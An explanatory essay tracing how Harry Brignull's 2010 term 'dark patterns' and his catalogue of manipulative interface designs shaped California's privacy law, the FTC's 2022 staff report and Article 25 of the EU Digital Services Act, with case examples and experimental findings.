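# Harry Brignull's influence on dark-pattern regulation in the EU, UK and US

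## The term "dark patterns" and Brignull's first remedies, 2010 to 2018

A dark pattern is an interface design that tricks or manipulates people into choices they would not otherwise have made. Examples include a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to a plane ticket and a gym membership that takes a minute to start but requires a letter to cancel. Harry Brignull, a British user-experience designer, coined the term in 2010. In 2020, California voters approved a privacy law that defines dark patterns, and US federal, EU and UK authorities have since written rules and guidance on the same designs. How much of this comes from Brignull depends on whether one counts the term, the names of particular tricks, the definition or the remedy. He later changed his mind about the remedy.

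### The name and the website

In *Dark Patterns*, a blog post of 8 July, Brignull (2010) proposed the term and asked other designers for examples to use in a conference talk that September. Designers already used "antipattern" for bad design that comes from laziness or error, but they had no word for design carefully crafted, with a good grasp of psychology, to make users act against their own wishes. Brignull excluded outright scams, which he thought clumsy and easy to spot. He meant the practices of respectable businesses, such as budget airlines that put insurance in the basket unasked and social networks (he named Facebook) that make it hard to make content private again.

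The website darkpatterns.org followed in August 2010. Brignull's 2011 article *Dark Patterns*, in the web-design magazine A List Apart, describes the site as a pattern library, a catalogue of recurring designs, intended for "naming and shaming" deceptive interfaces and the companies behind them. The site was a wiki, and anyone with a free account could add screenshots. Its front page defined dark patterns as "User Interfaces that are designed to trick people" and stressed that they "are not mistakes". The definition therefore required intent. A form that confused people unintentionally was an antipattern, no matter how much money it made.

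The examples appeared under short type names that lasted. Dark Patterns' *Sneak into Basket* shows a page from the British electronics retailer Comet in August 2010, where a pre-ticked box at the bottom of the screen added an iPad case to a shopper's iPad order. "Hidden costs" appear only at the end of the checkout. Dark Patterns' *Hidden Costs* shows Hotels.com listing a room at £187 a night, then adding more than £50 in taxes, fees and guest charges when the customer tries to book it. A "roach motel", named after the cockroach trap, is easy to enter and hard to leave. Dark Patterns' *Roach Motel* describes LA Fitness, an American gym chain that let people join online but made them cancel by post.

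"Trick questions" seem to mean one thing at a glance but mean another when read carefully. Ryanair used one from 2010 to 2013, and Brignull's site, Deceptive Patterns, records it under the pattern's later name, *Trick wording*. The airline told passengers to select their country of residence from a menu, and anyone who did so bought travel insurance. To refuse it, passengers had to scroll through the countries to "No travel insurance required", which Ryanair had placed between Latvia and Lithuania.

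"Forced continuity" is a free trial that rolls over into a paid subscription without a proper reminder or an easy way out. Brignull's 2011 article reproduces the card form of a well-known credit rating service. The form's opening line suggested that the company wanted card details to verify identity, and only people who read to the end would learn that it meant to bill the card every month. The site first called this trick "Silent Credit Card Roll-over" but, according to Dark Patterns' *Forced Continuity*, dropped that label because marketers already said "forced continuity". "Bait and switch", another entry in the catalogue, was an old term from shop retailing. Some of the vocabulary therefore came from the trades Brignull was criticising, even in the part of the work that looks most like his own.

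### Three sign-up forms and an A/B test

In 2011 Brignull used A/B testing to explain why a decent company would end up with such screens. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a page to randomly selected groups of visitors and compares what each group does. It usually keeps whichever version produces more sales or sign-ups. Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in an article also titled *Dark Patterns*, note that large online services typically run dozens of these tests in parallel.

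Brignull asked readers to imagine such a test on three forms, each of which asks a new customer about marketing messages.

- Form A has opt-in boxes with clear labels. A customer who ignores them gets no marketing.
- Form B has two boxes. The label on the first uses a double negative and the label on the second does not, so that a tick means no in one place and yes in the other.
- Form C will not go through until the customer has picked an answer.

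Form B catches people in two ways. Customers who leave both boxes blank haven't opted out of the first kind of message, and customers who tick both have opted in to the second. To avoid both kinds, a customer has to read both labels closely and tick only the first box. Brignull compared the form to a trammel net, a fishing net with several layers that entangle fish in different ways.

In an invented example, 100 customers see each form, and 60 of them are in a hurry and skip whatever they can. Form A collects no permissions from those 60, and Form B collects one from each of them. Form C makes all 60 decide, and some will say no. Form B easily collects the most opt-ins, because the count does not distinguish people who missed the box from people who wanted the mail. Brignull gave no test data for this prediction, but it requires little more than the assumption that many people do not read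 forms.

Brignull concluded that over-zealous testing "may actually be causing the web to evolve toward dark patterns". He suggested face-to-face usability tests as a remedy, and in particular showing the chief executive a video reel of customers swearing at the website.

The argument does not fit well with his definition, though. A company that keeps whichever version wins can arrive at form B without anyone intending to deceive. Narayanan and colleagues make this point, and Brignull partly conceded it in the same 2011 article when he wrote that some businesses adopt dark patterns "by mistake or misadventure". By 2013 he was saying that they often came from conversion projects that had gone wrong in an unhealthy workplace. The discrepancy hardly matters in a designer's catalogue, but it matters a good deal in a statute, because a regulator who must prove careful crafting has a much harder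 case than one who need only show the effect on customers.

### A code of ethics and bad publicity

Brignull first called for a professional code of ethics, not legislation, in *Dark Patterns*, a 2010 talk to fellow designers at the UX Brighton conference (the video is dated 13 September 2010). In a short account of the talk, also titled *Dark Patterns*, Angeles adds that Brignull wanted professional associations to acknowledge that the practices were unethical, and likens the idea to medicine's "First, do no harm". Engadget's *'Dark Patterns' gives name and definition to scammy web design practices* explained that designers could cite the code to pushy bosses, and customers could cite it to reputable brands. Engadget promised to publish the code once it existed.

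A code of this kind usually carries no legal penalty, so publicity was meant to enforce it. The website's front page suggested how designers could refuse a client's order for opt-out insurance, by saying that it counted as unethical and would bring "unwanted bad press". By October 2010, trade coverage such as Digital Strategy Consulting's *Top brands named and shamed for web design tricks* (2010) was already listing Facebook, Yahoo, Ryanair and Comet among the accused companies.

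The audiobook seller Audible was Brignull's best evidence that shaming worked. In his 2011 account, a member of the wiki's community had criticized the company because customers who tried to buy a single audiobook were unknowingly signed up for a monthly membership. Within days Audible replied on the wiki that it was rewording its offers, and it invited the community to review the changes. The new version dropped the trick, and Brignull cited the episode as a sign that a "grass-roots wiki" could do some good.

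In the wiki's own record, the fix came a little more slowly. The screenshots date from May 2010, and Audible replied on 18 October and changed its checkout that month. The company thanked its critic by name, which is strong evidence that the criticism led to the change. The cause is less clear in other cases. Geni, a family-tree site, had made users untick 19 separate kinds of email notification. It introduced a single opt-out by December 2010, but the wiki says only that this was "likely" a response to its entry. Hotels.com began showing full prices up front in late 2010, but Brignull did not say that his site was the cause.

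Audible also reappeared in the site's Hall of Shame on 1 August 2017, when Gray's entry *Audible* (2017) listed the company again for forced continuity, this time for a free month that lapsed into a paid service. This design was different from the 2010 one and more ordinary, so calling it a plain relapse would be unfair, but the earlier episode had not committed the company to anything.

In his 2011 article, Brignull explains that these tricks survive because each one is small. A shop that adds $100 to a $20 purchase loses the customer, while a shop that adds a few dollars as an "order processing fee" mostly does not. If a business subtly deceives only some of its customers, the rest "will not know or care" and have no reason to go elsewhere. If customers are that inattentive, public shaming can affect only the few companies that journalists happen to cover. Brignull (2013), in *A paraphrased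 transcript of my talk at SMX Munich 2013*, still supported the method but claimed only that it had embarrassed "a few" offenders into changing.

### Regulation as "tricky", and the law already in force

In *Dark Patterns* (2011), Brignull considered regulation but set it aside in one sentence. Some people had suggested more of it, he wrote, "but this would be tricky as there are so many potential work-arounds". For the time being the website seemed to be making progress, and with continued pressure from designers "we can make a difference". His own listing dates the article to 1 November 2011, before his turn to enforced law.

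The worry about work-arounds was reasonable. Brignull's own examples of free trials showed how hard it could be to separate honest designs from dishonest ones. Apple's MobileMe service explained its terms prominently and emailed a reminder seven days before charging. A DVD rental company explained its terms just as clearly at sign-up but sent no reminder, and Brignull could not say whether that made it dishonest. Both companies would have met a requirement for clear notice, but requiring reminders might have made the rental company's free trial unviable.

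The article did not mention that broad laws against trickery already existed. In Europe, the main one was the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005, which then also covered the UK. *Legislation in the European Union*, a chapter of Brignull's later book *Deceptive Patterns*, explains the directive's tests. A practice is unfair if the trader falls short of the care expected of a professional ("professional diligence") and the practice substantially changes, or is likely to change, the economic choices an average consumer makes. The directive also bans misleading acts and omissions, and aggressive practices that significantly impair free choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Regulators do not have to prove intent. The directive also blacklists 31 practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including bait and switch and false claims that an offer is about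 to expire. An authority only has to show that the trader used a blacklisted practice, whereas any other practice requires a slow, detailed argument about the average consumer.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither test mentions interfaces, but both can apply to them. Narayanan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that many dark patterns "are already unlawful".

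By these tests, Brignull's early reading of the law looks too pessimistic. He thought the credit rating service's card form clever because it "steers clear of any legal issues", and in 2013 he said much the same of trammel-net tick boxes on the Royal Mail's website. But the UCPD covers information presented in a way likely to deceive the average consumer, and a card form whose first line suggests the opposite of its last is at least a fair candidate. The directive could also have supported his code of ethics, since, as he notes in his later book, a company that ignores widely used professional guidelines may be failing in professional diligence.

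His point about enforcement was better supported. The first post, in July 2010, had included emails that make people log in with a long-forgotten password before they can unsubscribe. He noted that the 2008 rules under CAN-SPAM, the US law on commercial email, specifically forbade this, but that senders widely ignored them. According to the "Sneaking" chapter of *Deceptive Patterns*, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive specifically banned another of his types, "sneak into basket", across the EU in 2014.

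### From a practitioner's list to a research scheme

For some years, mostly designers used the term; *Deceptive by Design*, a scholarly history, dates its entry into the mainstream to around 2016. Academic researchers had made little use of it before *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018), in which Gray, Kou and colleagues at Purdue University studied what practitioners meant by it. They spent two months collecting 118 examples: 45 from social media, 40 from practitioners' blogs, 19 from news outlets, 10 from their own use of products and only 4 from darkpatterns.org.

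The researchers first tried to sort the collection using Brignull's eleven types. Most examples fitted somewhere, but the types overlapped and differed in kind: "disguised ad" describes a sort of content, while "misdirection" is a general strategy that could appear anywhere. They then recoded the whole collection and grouped the old types and several new ones under five strategies.

| Strategy | What the designer does | Brignull's types kept | Types added |
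|---|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Interrupts the user's task again and again | None | None |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it need be, to put people off | Roach motel, price comparison prevention | Intermediate currency |
| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays relevant information | Forced continuity, hidden costs, sneak into basket, bait and switch | None |
| Interface interference | Favours some choices over others through the layout or wording | Disguised ad, trick questions, misdirection (as part of aesthetic manipulation) | Hidden information, preselection, aesthetic manipulation, toying with emotion, false hierarchy |
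| Forced action | Demands some act before the user can go on | Privacy Zuckering (tricking people into sharing too much), friend spam (as part of social pyramid) | Social pyramid, gamification |

The scheme keeps all eleven of Brignull's types, nine of them under their original names. Its nagging category was new. For example, an Instagram prompt that offers "Not Now" and "OK" but never "No" wears people down without deceiving them. Including nagging moved the field some way from trickery towards pressure, which Brignull's early definition did not clearly cover.

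Gray and colleagues were also dissatisfied with the definition. They asked whose interests a designer should consider, whether people sometimes want a product to trick them (into exercising, for example), and whether an innocent design could become dark as its use changed. Their own scheme still depends partly on intent, because it sorts designs by the designer's likely motive, which the researchers had to infer from a screenshot. The sample also can't show how common each strategy is, since it consists of examples that designers and journalists had chosen to complain about. However, the scheme gave later researchers categories at a consistent level, and Brignull's names remained recognizable within them.

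The paper was discouraging about his first remedy. Professional bodies for interaction designers and user-experience practitioners had codes of conduct by then, but these bound only the people who chose to join, and only loosely. Existing codes generally did not anticipate deception. Doctors and architects need a licence to practise, which can be taken away, but user-experience designers did not need one.

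## California's privacy law and the FTC report, 2018 to 2022

The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2019), known as the DETOUR Act, was the first major federal bill against dark patterns in the United States. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced it on 9 April 2019. Under the bill, large online companies could have set up a professional standards body, registered with the FTC, that could fine, suspend or expel its members, powers that design associations lacked. This resembled Brignull's code of ethics with penalties added, although the members would have been companies and not designers. One weakness was that the FTC could not have used the act against a company that relied in good faith on the body's guidance.

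### The DETOUR bill and *Deceived by Design*

The bill applied to online services with more than 100 million logged-in users in any 30-day period. It prohibited them from designing an interface to obtain consent or data if the design had the "purpose or substantial effect" of obscuring, subverting or impairing users' autonomy, decision-making or choice. The FTC could therefore have won a case by proving either that the company intended such an effect or that the design substantially had one.

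The bill would also have regulated the testing that Brignull had blamed in 2011 for the spread of dark patterns. Companies would have needed each user's informed consent before sorting people into groups for behavioural experiments. They would also have had to submit their behavioural research to an independent review board and disclose, at least every 90 days, any experiments aimed at engagement or sales. The idea probably did not come from Brignull. Warner had asked the FTC in 2014 to investigate a Facebook experiment that altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people, according to his office's press release, *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Ban Manipulative 'Dark Patterns'* (2019).

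The term "dark patterns" appears in the press release but not in the bill. The release defines them as interfaces "designed to intentionally manipulate users into taking actions they would otherwise not take". This definition is narrower than the bill's own test. It is close to Brignull's early definition, which also included intent, though the release doesn't mention him.

Its examples are closer to those in *Deceived by Design*, a report that the publicly funded Norwegian Consumer Council published in June 2018. The Council examined the privacy choices that Facebook, Google and Microsoft's Windows 10 offered users around the time the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. It looked at default settings, the effort each option took, the wording, rewards and punishments, and whether users could put off the decision. Facebook, for instance, warned users that if they refused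 face recognition, it would be unable to detect strangers using their photos to impersonate them. The Council criticized Facebook and Google more heavily than Windows 10. The senators likewise complained in their release that "agree" was the default and the more private option was several screens away.

*Deceived by Design* used Brignull's term in its subtitle but applied it to a narrower subject, consent to the use of personal data. It questioned whether people steered by such designs had given valid consent. Because the Council had studied only the screens, it could not say how many people the designs had swayed.

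The DETOUR bill never passed. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists its last action as referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?* reports that senators later included it in a broader privacy bill, the SAFE DATA Act, but dropped its language from a newer version. American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* objected that the bill's definition was loose enough to cover many internet services. California still adopted much of the bill's wording.

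### The California definition

The campaign group Californians for Consumer Privacy proposed the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA) as a ballot measure. Voters approved it in November 2020, and most of it took effect in January 2023. The act defines a dark pattern as a user interface designed or manipulated with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

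The closest match in the U.S. Senate bill is a clause on how the FTC should recognize an unfair or deceptive practice. It covers a practice with either the purpose or the "substantial effect, of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making, or choice". California's definition has the same eleven words in the same order, which is unlikely to be chance. Its drafters took the wording from the bill, left out "purpose", and used it to define Brignull's term, which the bill had avoided.

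Because the CPRA's definition leaves out "purpose", an interface that misleads people by accident can be a dark pattern, while a deliberate trick that fools nobody isn't one. The reverse is true under Brignull's definition, which requires intent. A few months after the vote, slides from the Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a Washington think tank, still quoted his version, in which an interface is "carefully crafted to trick users". California adopted his term but not his test of intent, and the CPRA's definition includes none of his names for types of dark pattern.

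The CPRA uses the definition mainly to decide what counts as consent. The statute requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, a formula from the GDPR. It excludes acceptance of broad terms of use, closing or hovering over a piece of content, and agreement obtained through dark patterns. The law firm Ballard Spahr's summary, *FTC Workshop Signals Increased Regulatory Focus on Dark Patterns*, also highlights the dark-pattern exclusion.

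The rule targets the commercial reason for using the trick. In Brignull's hypothetical test of three sign-up forms, the confusing form won because the company counted every opt-in as a success. If the law treats those opt-ins as void, the company cannot lawfully use them.

In March 2021 California's attorney general issued a rule, under an earlier privacy law, on how customers could tell a business to stop selling their data. Among other things, the rule banned double negatives such as "Don't Not Sell My Personal Information" and forcing customers to search through a privacy policy for the opt-out. Brignull's example of a confusing form had also relied partly on double negatives.

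The California Privacy Protection Agency, which the CPRA created, then wrote regulations on dark patterns generally. Under its first draft, in July 2022, an interface's effect determined whether it was a dark pattern, "regardless of a business's intent". The final version of March 2023 is a little softer, making intent a factor to consider but not a decisive one. An interface that unintentionally impairs people's choices may still be a dark pattern if the business learns of the problem and does not fix it. Deliberately avoiding the evidence can also count against the business.

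### A cookie banner under the two tests

California generally allows businesses to share a customer's data until the customer objects, but after an opt-out they need consent to start again. An online shop, for example, might seek consent from a customer who opted out last year by showing a banner with a large green "Accept all" button and a small grey one marked "Preferences", which opens a page of switches that are all turned on. The shop might have used a software supplier's template for the banner without looking at it closely.

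The shop's banner is an antipattern by Brignull's 2010 definition, at least on the shop's part, because the shop didn't design it to trick anyone. Under the CPRA, it could still be a dark pattern despite the shop's lack of intent. Suppose the shop tries a second banner, with "Accept all" and "Decline all" buttons of equal size, and acceptance falls from 80 customers in 100 to 40. A drop that large would be strong evidence that the first banner had a substantial effect.

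A regulator might not need the test, because the 2023 regulations give a choice between "Accept all" and "Preferences" as an example of an unequal choice. Accepting takes one step and refusing takes more. A banner that breaks this rule "may be considered a dark pattern". The shop could still argue that it acted in good faith, but that argument would be much weaker if it had seen the test results and kept the banner.

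Under the consent rule, the shop also can't safely rely on any of the clicks from the 80 customers who accepted. About half of them would have accepted anyway, but the shop can't tell which half.

### The FTC workshop of April 2021

At the federal level, the FTC started with a public one-day online workshop on 29 April 2021. The agenda (FTC, 2021) lists Warner among the opening speakers and Brignull, as founder of darkpatterns.org, on the first panel, "What Are Dark Patterns, and Why Are They Employed?" Arunesh Mathur, who had worked on the academic studies, was on the same panel. Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council spoke on the next panel, about effects on consumers. Brignull was not on the last panel, which discussed possible remedies.

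The FTC's event page for the workshop, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* (2021), describes interfaces that "intentionally or unintentionally" have the effect of obscuring, subverting or impairing consumer autonomy, decision-making or choice. This description does not require deliberate trickery, as Brignull's test does. Its second half again uses DETOUR's wording, with "consumer" in place of "user". Just before the workshop, Hendrix and Sinders (2021) pointed out in *Taking Action on Dark Patterns* that the agency's interest was not new, since Commissioner Rohit Chopra had issued a statement on dark patterns in September 2020.

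The lawyers Gordon and Rothermel (2021) reported in *FTC Holds Workshop on "Dark Patterns" and Seeks Public Comments* that panelists found the term useful in general but inadequate for legal purposes. According to Built In, an FTC official closed the workshop by promising "aggressive" enforcement.

### The September 2022 staff report

On 15 September 2022, the FTC released its staff report, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, which credits Brignull with the term. In their presentation to the commissioners, staff defined dark patterns as designs that "trick or manipulate users" into choices they would otherwise have avoided and that could harm them (FTC, 2022, transcript). The definition uses Brignull's word "trick", but "manipulate" also covers pressure, and harm is an element of unfairness under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

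The body of the report sorts dark patterns into four groups by their effect on the consumer. Staff illustrated each group with a case the FTC had already brought.

- **False beliefs.** Credit Karma, a personal finance company, tested two messages. One told people that they were pre-approved for a credit card and the other that they had excellent odds of approval. More people clicked on the first, so the company used it, although the FTC alleged that it was false. The proposed settlement was $3 million.
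- **Hidden or delayed information.** The lender LendingClub promised no hidden fees, according to the FTC, and then deducted hundreds or even thousands of dollars from the loans it paid out.
- **Unauthorized charges.** Amazon billed parents for purchases that children made inside apps that had looked free. It had to make more than $70 million in refunds available.
- **Subverted privacy choices.** Vizio, a television maker, had a default setting that recorded what people watched. The only notice that some owners received was a vague pop-up that disappeared after a minute.

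Brignull's names play a larger part in the appendix, which lists individual types under eight headings.

| Heading in the FTC appendix | Names also in Brignull's catalogue | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements | None | False activity messages, deceptive testimonials and celebrity endorsements, pressure from characters children trust |
| Scarcity | None | False low stock, false high demand |
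| Urgency | None | Baseless countdown timers, false time limits, false discounts |
| Obstruction | Price comparison prevention | Roadblocks to cancellation, immortal accounts |
| Sneaking or information hiding | Sneak into basket, hidden costs, forced continuity | Hidden information, drip pricing, intermediate currency |
| Interface interference | Misdirection, disguised ads, bait and switch | False hierarchy |
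| Coerced action | Friend spam | Unauthorized transactions, auto-play, nagging, forced registration, pay-to-play |
| Asymmetric choice | Trick questions, confirm shaming | Preselection, subverting privacy preferences |

The FTC's 2022 report lists all eleven types that Gray and colleagues worked from in 2018, nine of them under the same or nearly the same names. It uses plainer names for the other two, changing "roach motel" to "roadblocks to cancellation" and "privacy Zuckering" to "subverting privacy preferences". "Confirm shaming", a later addition to Brignull's site, means wording the refusal so that people feel bad about choosing it.

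Most of the rest came from academic work. Nagging, intermediate currency and false hierarchy are from Gray and colleagues. The false stock warnings and countdown timers appear in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), in which Mathur and colleagues used software to search about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 instances of dark patterns. Brignull's names make up a minority of the list, and none appear under the first three headings.

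The report was a staff document and created no new rule or law. The commissioners voted 5–0 to release it, according to Venable's *The FTC Brings More Light to Dark Patterns in New Staff Report* (2022), but Commissioner Noah Phillips said that he voted to publish it because it was a staff report and not the commission's own. To act against a company, the FTC still had to prove a violation of Section 5 or of another statute that it enforced, such as the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). ROSCA requires companies selling online subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent to the charge and provide a simple way to cancel. Congress passed it in December 2010, five months after Brignull's first post, without using his term.

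### An experiment with identity theft protection

Some of the report's best evidence on how strongly dark patterns affect people comes from *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), by the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz. Strahilevitz had presented it at the workshop. In their first experiment, almost 2,000 American adults answered questions about privacy. Luguri and Strahilevitz then offered them an identity theft protection plan with a free trial followed by a monthly fee, and let them believe the offer was real. The researchers randomly chose which version of the screens each person saw.

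The control group could accept or decline. The mild group saw "Accept and continue (recommended)" next to "Other options". Anyone who chose the second had to select a statement such as "I do not want to protect my data or credit history" and explain why. The aggressive group went through the same steps, but people who kept refusing had to view pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second timer. They then faced a trick question about whether they were sure they wanted to decline, and answering "No, cancel" signed them up.

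| Group | Share who signed up |
|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the screens probably caused the differences. More than half of the sign-ups in the mild group, and nearly three quarters of those in the aggressive group, would not have happened on the neutral screen. People were about as willing to sign up at $8.99 a month as at $2.99.

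These results fit a law like California's better than they fit Brignull's definition, because they measure a substantial effect without establishing what the designer intended. They also show a weakness in naming and shaming. The aggressive screens made people angry, but the mild ones more than doubled sign-ups without provoking a noticeable backlash, so a company that used only mild ones would have had little bad publicity to fear. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version.

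The first experiment combined several tricks, so it can't show which ones were effective. A second, larger experiment tested them separately and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective. Neither experiment shows how often people encounter such screens in ordinary life.

### A loose label for old cases

Phillips also disliked the term. He told the meeting that it painted "an ominous picture" but didn't help businesses or consumers work out which practices were illegal. He gave the example of a shop that makes customers who want to withhold their email address click a message saying that they don't want to save 25%. People may not like it, he said, but it does not violate Section 5. This practice, known as confirm shaming, is in the appendix. Commissioner Christine Wilson also acknowledged that not all dark patterns are illegal, so a company that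 treated the appendix as a list of offences would be misreading the law.

Berin Szoka, president of the think tank TechFreedom, argued in the public comments that a general complaint about manipulation does not prove the substantial injury that the unfairness test requires, because critics have made that complaint about every kind of advertising. According to Publicnow (2022), even Daniel Kaufman, the official who had given the workshop's closing remarks, wrote with Randy Shaheen after moving to private practice that the workshop's definition covered "virtually anything that manipulated or swayed consumer choice" without explaining when such conduct becomes unlawful.

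Others argued that the term added nothing. *Stop with the Legal Verbal Circum-stratagizing*, a commentary from the law firm Reed Smith, observed that regulators had policed such conduct for decades without a new word for it. *Dark Patterns: A New Legal Standard or Just a Catchy Name?*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, cited dozens of earlier cases over hidden disclosures and burdensome cancellation as proof that the FTC had long pursued dark patterns "by whatever name". The record supports the firms' account of earlier enforcement. In 2013, for example, the social network Path paid $800,000 to settle charges that it had collected people's phone contacts even when they had not chosen that option. The Network Advertising Initiative, an advertising trade group, argued in an op-ed quoted by Digiday that existing powers made legislation on dark patterns unnecessary.

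In *The FTC's Efforts to Label Practices "Dark Patterns"* (2023), the technology policy think tank ITIF went further, warning that critics could use such a vague term against any design they disliked merely because a company had tested it on users. FTC staff had been more careful, treating testing as a sign of dark patterns when a company used it to deceive people or push them into harmful choices. Credit Karma is a fair example. The fear of new penalties is also hard to reconcile with the report, which changed no legal test. Vagueness is a more serious problem in California, where the term decides whether consent is valid. Regulators there responded with rules detailed enough to cover how the buttons on a banner compare.

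Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, who was acting chair at the time of the workshop, accepted part of the criticism. She told the FTC meeting that staff had not invented the term and that she would gladly adopt a more precise one if it appeared. But she thought people generally understood it, perhaps better than "consumer welfare standard", which antitrust lawyers use constantly and define in different ways. She also recommended the appendix as a catalogue for consumer groups, reporters, researchers, legislators and businesses that wanted to clean up their own designs.

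That claim is more modest, and easier to defend, than saying that the term makes anything illegal. A lawyer looking for precedents by industry might never put together cases about a loan, a television setting and a children's game. Sorting them by design shows that the companies hid a fee, a recording and a charge in similar ways. Even the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center that doubted there was much harm beyond what the law already prohibited, called the term "a useful shorthand" in its *"Bringing Dark Patterns to Light" FTC Workshop Public Comment*. It asked the FTC to support studies that would separate conduct the law already covered from harmful designs it did not cover.

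## European and British rules, 2018 to 2023

In December 2020, a month after California's vote, the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on the duties of online platforms. The draft had no article on interface design. Jaursch (2022) writes in *Strengthening EU Proposals on Deceptive Platform Design* that EU lawmakers had long focused on removing illegal content and had only recently begun to consider how platforms design their interfaces.

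The GDPR's conditions for consent began to apply in May 2018. CNIL, the French data protection authority, published a report on interface design and privacy in January 2019. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, published a report in February 2022 recommending changes to consumer law. Jaursch drew on both reports, and on academic work by Mathur and others, to argue that the Digital Services Act (DSA) needed an article on design.

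### How the ban entered the DSA

In November 2021, the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, proposed a ban that covered only online marketplaces, which were not to deceive or manipulate people "by subverting or impairing their autonomy, decision-making or choices". This wording is almost identical to the phrase California had taken from the DETOUR bill. The American wording had probably reached Brussels by then, perhaps through academic papers rather than from the bill itself.

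Parliament wanted a wider ban. Its amendments of 20 January 2022, published as the European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022), included a new Article 13a for all "intermediary services", a category that takes in internet access providers as well as platforms. As Jaursch sets it out, the article had a general ban on interfaces that distort or impair free and informed choice, followed by a list of specific ones:

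- giving one consent option more visual prominence than another
- asking for consent again and again, especially through pop-ups
- asking for consent from people who have already objected to the use of their data
- urging users to change a setting they have already chosen
- making a service harder to cancel than to join

The third item covered objections made by "automated means", such as a browser setting, as Bertuzzi reported in *MEPs adopt Digital Services Act with significant last-minute changes*. The Commission could have updated the list through a delegated act, which is faster than amending the law.

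Article 13a became Article 25 in the final text of the Digital Services Act, dated October 2022. It protects only users of online platforms, which are services such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores that publish what their users supply. It does not cover an airline or a gym selling through its own website, so it would not have applied to Ryanair's insurance menu or LA Fitness's cancellation by post.

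### Article 25 paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bans platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that "otherwise materially distorts or impairs" their ability to make free and informed decisions. The phrase "materially distorts" comes from the UCPD, but "manipulates" is new to EU law, and the act does not define it. Maastricht University's *Destination 'dark patterns'* objects that philosophers have never agreed on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and that such a vague ban may prove weak in practice.

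Paragraph 2 is the exclusion. The ban "shall not apply to practices covered by" the UCPD or the GDPR.

Paragraph 3 lets the Commission issue guidelines on how the ban applies to particular practices, and names three: giving some choices more prominence, repeatedly asking for a choice that the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. Parliament's list had prohibited all three outright. The final text omits the rule on automated objections. It also drops the word "visual" before "prominence", as Jaursch had recommended, because a smart speaker has no screen. Maastricht University thinks the change from prohibition to guidance is sensible, because a prominent button may serve the user as easily as the company. It also matches the second practice to "nagging", a term from Gray and colleagues, and the third to "roach motel", Brignull's term, though the act uses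 neither.

Brignull's term "dark patterns" appears in Recital 67 of the Digital Services Act. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which guide courts but impose no duties by themselves. Recital 67 describes dark patterns as practices that materially distort or impair people's ability to choose, "either on purpose or in effect". Brignull's early definition covered only deliberate practices. The closest American parallel is the DETOUR bill's "purpose or substantial effect", since California kept only the effect. The rest of the recital combines two earlier drafts, taking "undesired decisions which have negative consequences" from the Council's version and the reference to an interface's "structure, design or functionalities" from Parliament's.

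According to the *About us* page of Brignull's Deceptive Patterns site, the DSA and the CPRA have adopted the site's "concepts and terminology". The DSA did adopt the term "dark patterns" and, loosely, the idea, but it contains none of Brignull's names for types of dark pattern, and its definition is not his. The drafts that Jaursch compares show Council and Parliament wording at each step and no sign that Brignull took part.

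### A subscription and a cookie banner

Suppose customers can join a video platform's monthly subscription in two clicks but must go through six screens to cancel, including one that asks them to reconsider. Paragraph 3 names this practice, but the platform is a trader dealing with a consumer, so the UCPD covers the cancellation process and paragraph 2 exempts it from the ban. Consumer authorities had already used the UCPD in such a case. Amazon made it simpler to cancel Prime subscriptions in July 2022 after talks with the Commission and national authorities, according to Maastricht University.

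If the same platform shows visitors a cookie banner with a large "Accept all" button and a small link to a settings page, the banner could be a dark pattern under California's 2023 regulations. In the EU, the GDPR covers the banner because it asks for consent to use personal data, so the ban again does not apply. Data protection authorities handle it instead. In September 2021 they formed a task force to coordinate their responses to hundreds of complaints about cookie banners from noyb, an Austrian privacy group, according to BCLP's *EU Cookie Banners*.

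The scope of Article 25 depends on what "covered" means. If a practice is covered whenever the UCPD or GDPR applies to it, Article 25 applies to almost no screen on which a platform sells to a consumer or asks for personal data. If a practice is covered only when one of those laws prohibits it, Article 25 still applies to practices that neither prohibits. The first reading is more natural, but it makes paragraph 3 hard to explain, because it would leave the Commission very little to give guidance about.

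Even on the first reading, the ban still covers some practices. The UCPD protects consumers but not businesses, whereas Article 25 protects anyone who uses the platform, so the ban applies if a small shop pays a marketplace for a seller's account and then has to get through the same six screens to close it. It probably also applies to a well-hidden form for reporting illegal posts, which involves neither a sale nor consent to data use. Jaursch mentions that Germany had fined Facebook under a national law over such a form.

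These cases are a small part of what Brignull had been collecting since 2010. The DSA leaves the rest to earlier laws. Di Porto and Egberts (2024) argue in *The collective welfare dimension of dark patterns regulation* that existing laws cannot deal with the collective harm from dark patterns, such as lost trust in markets and unfair competition.

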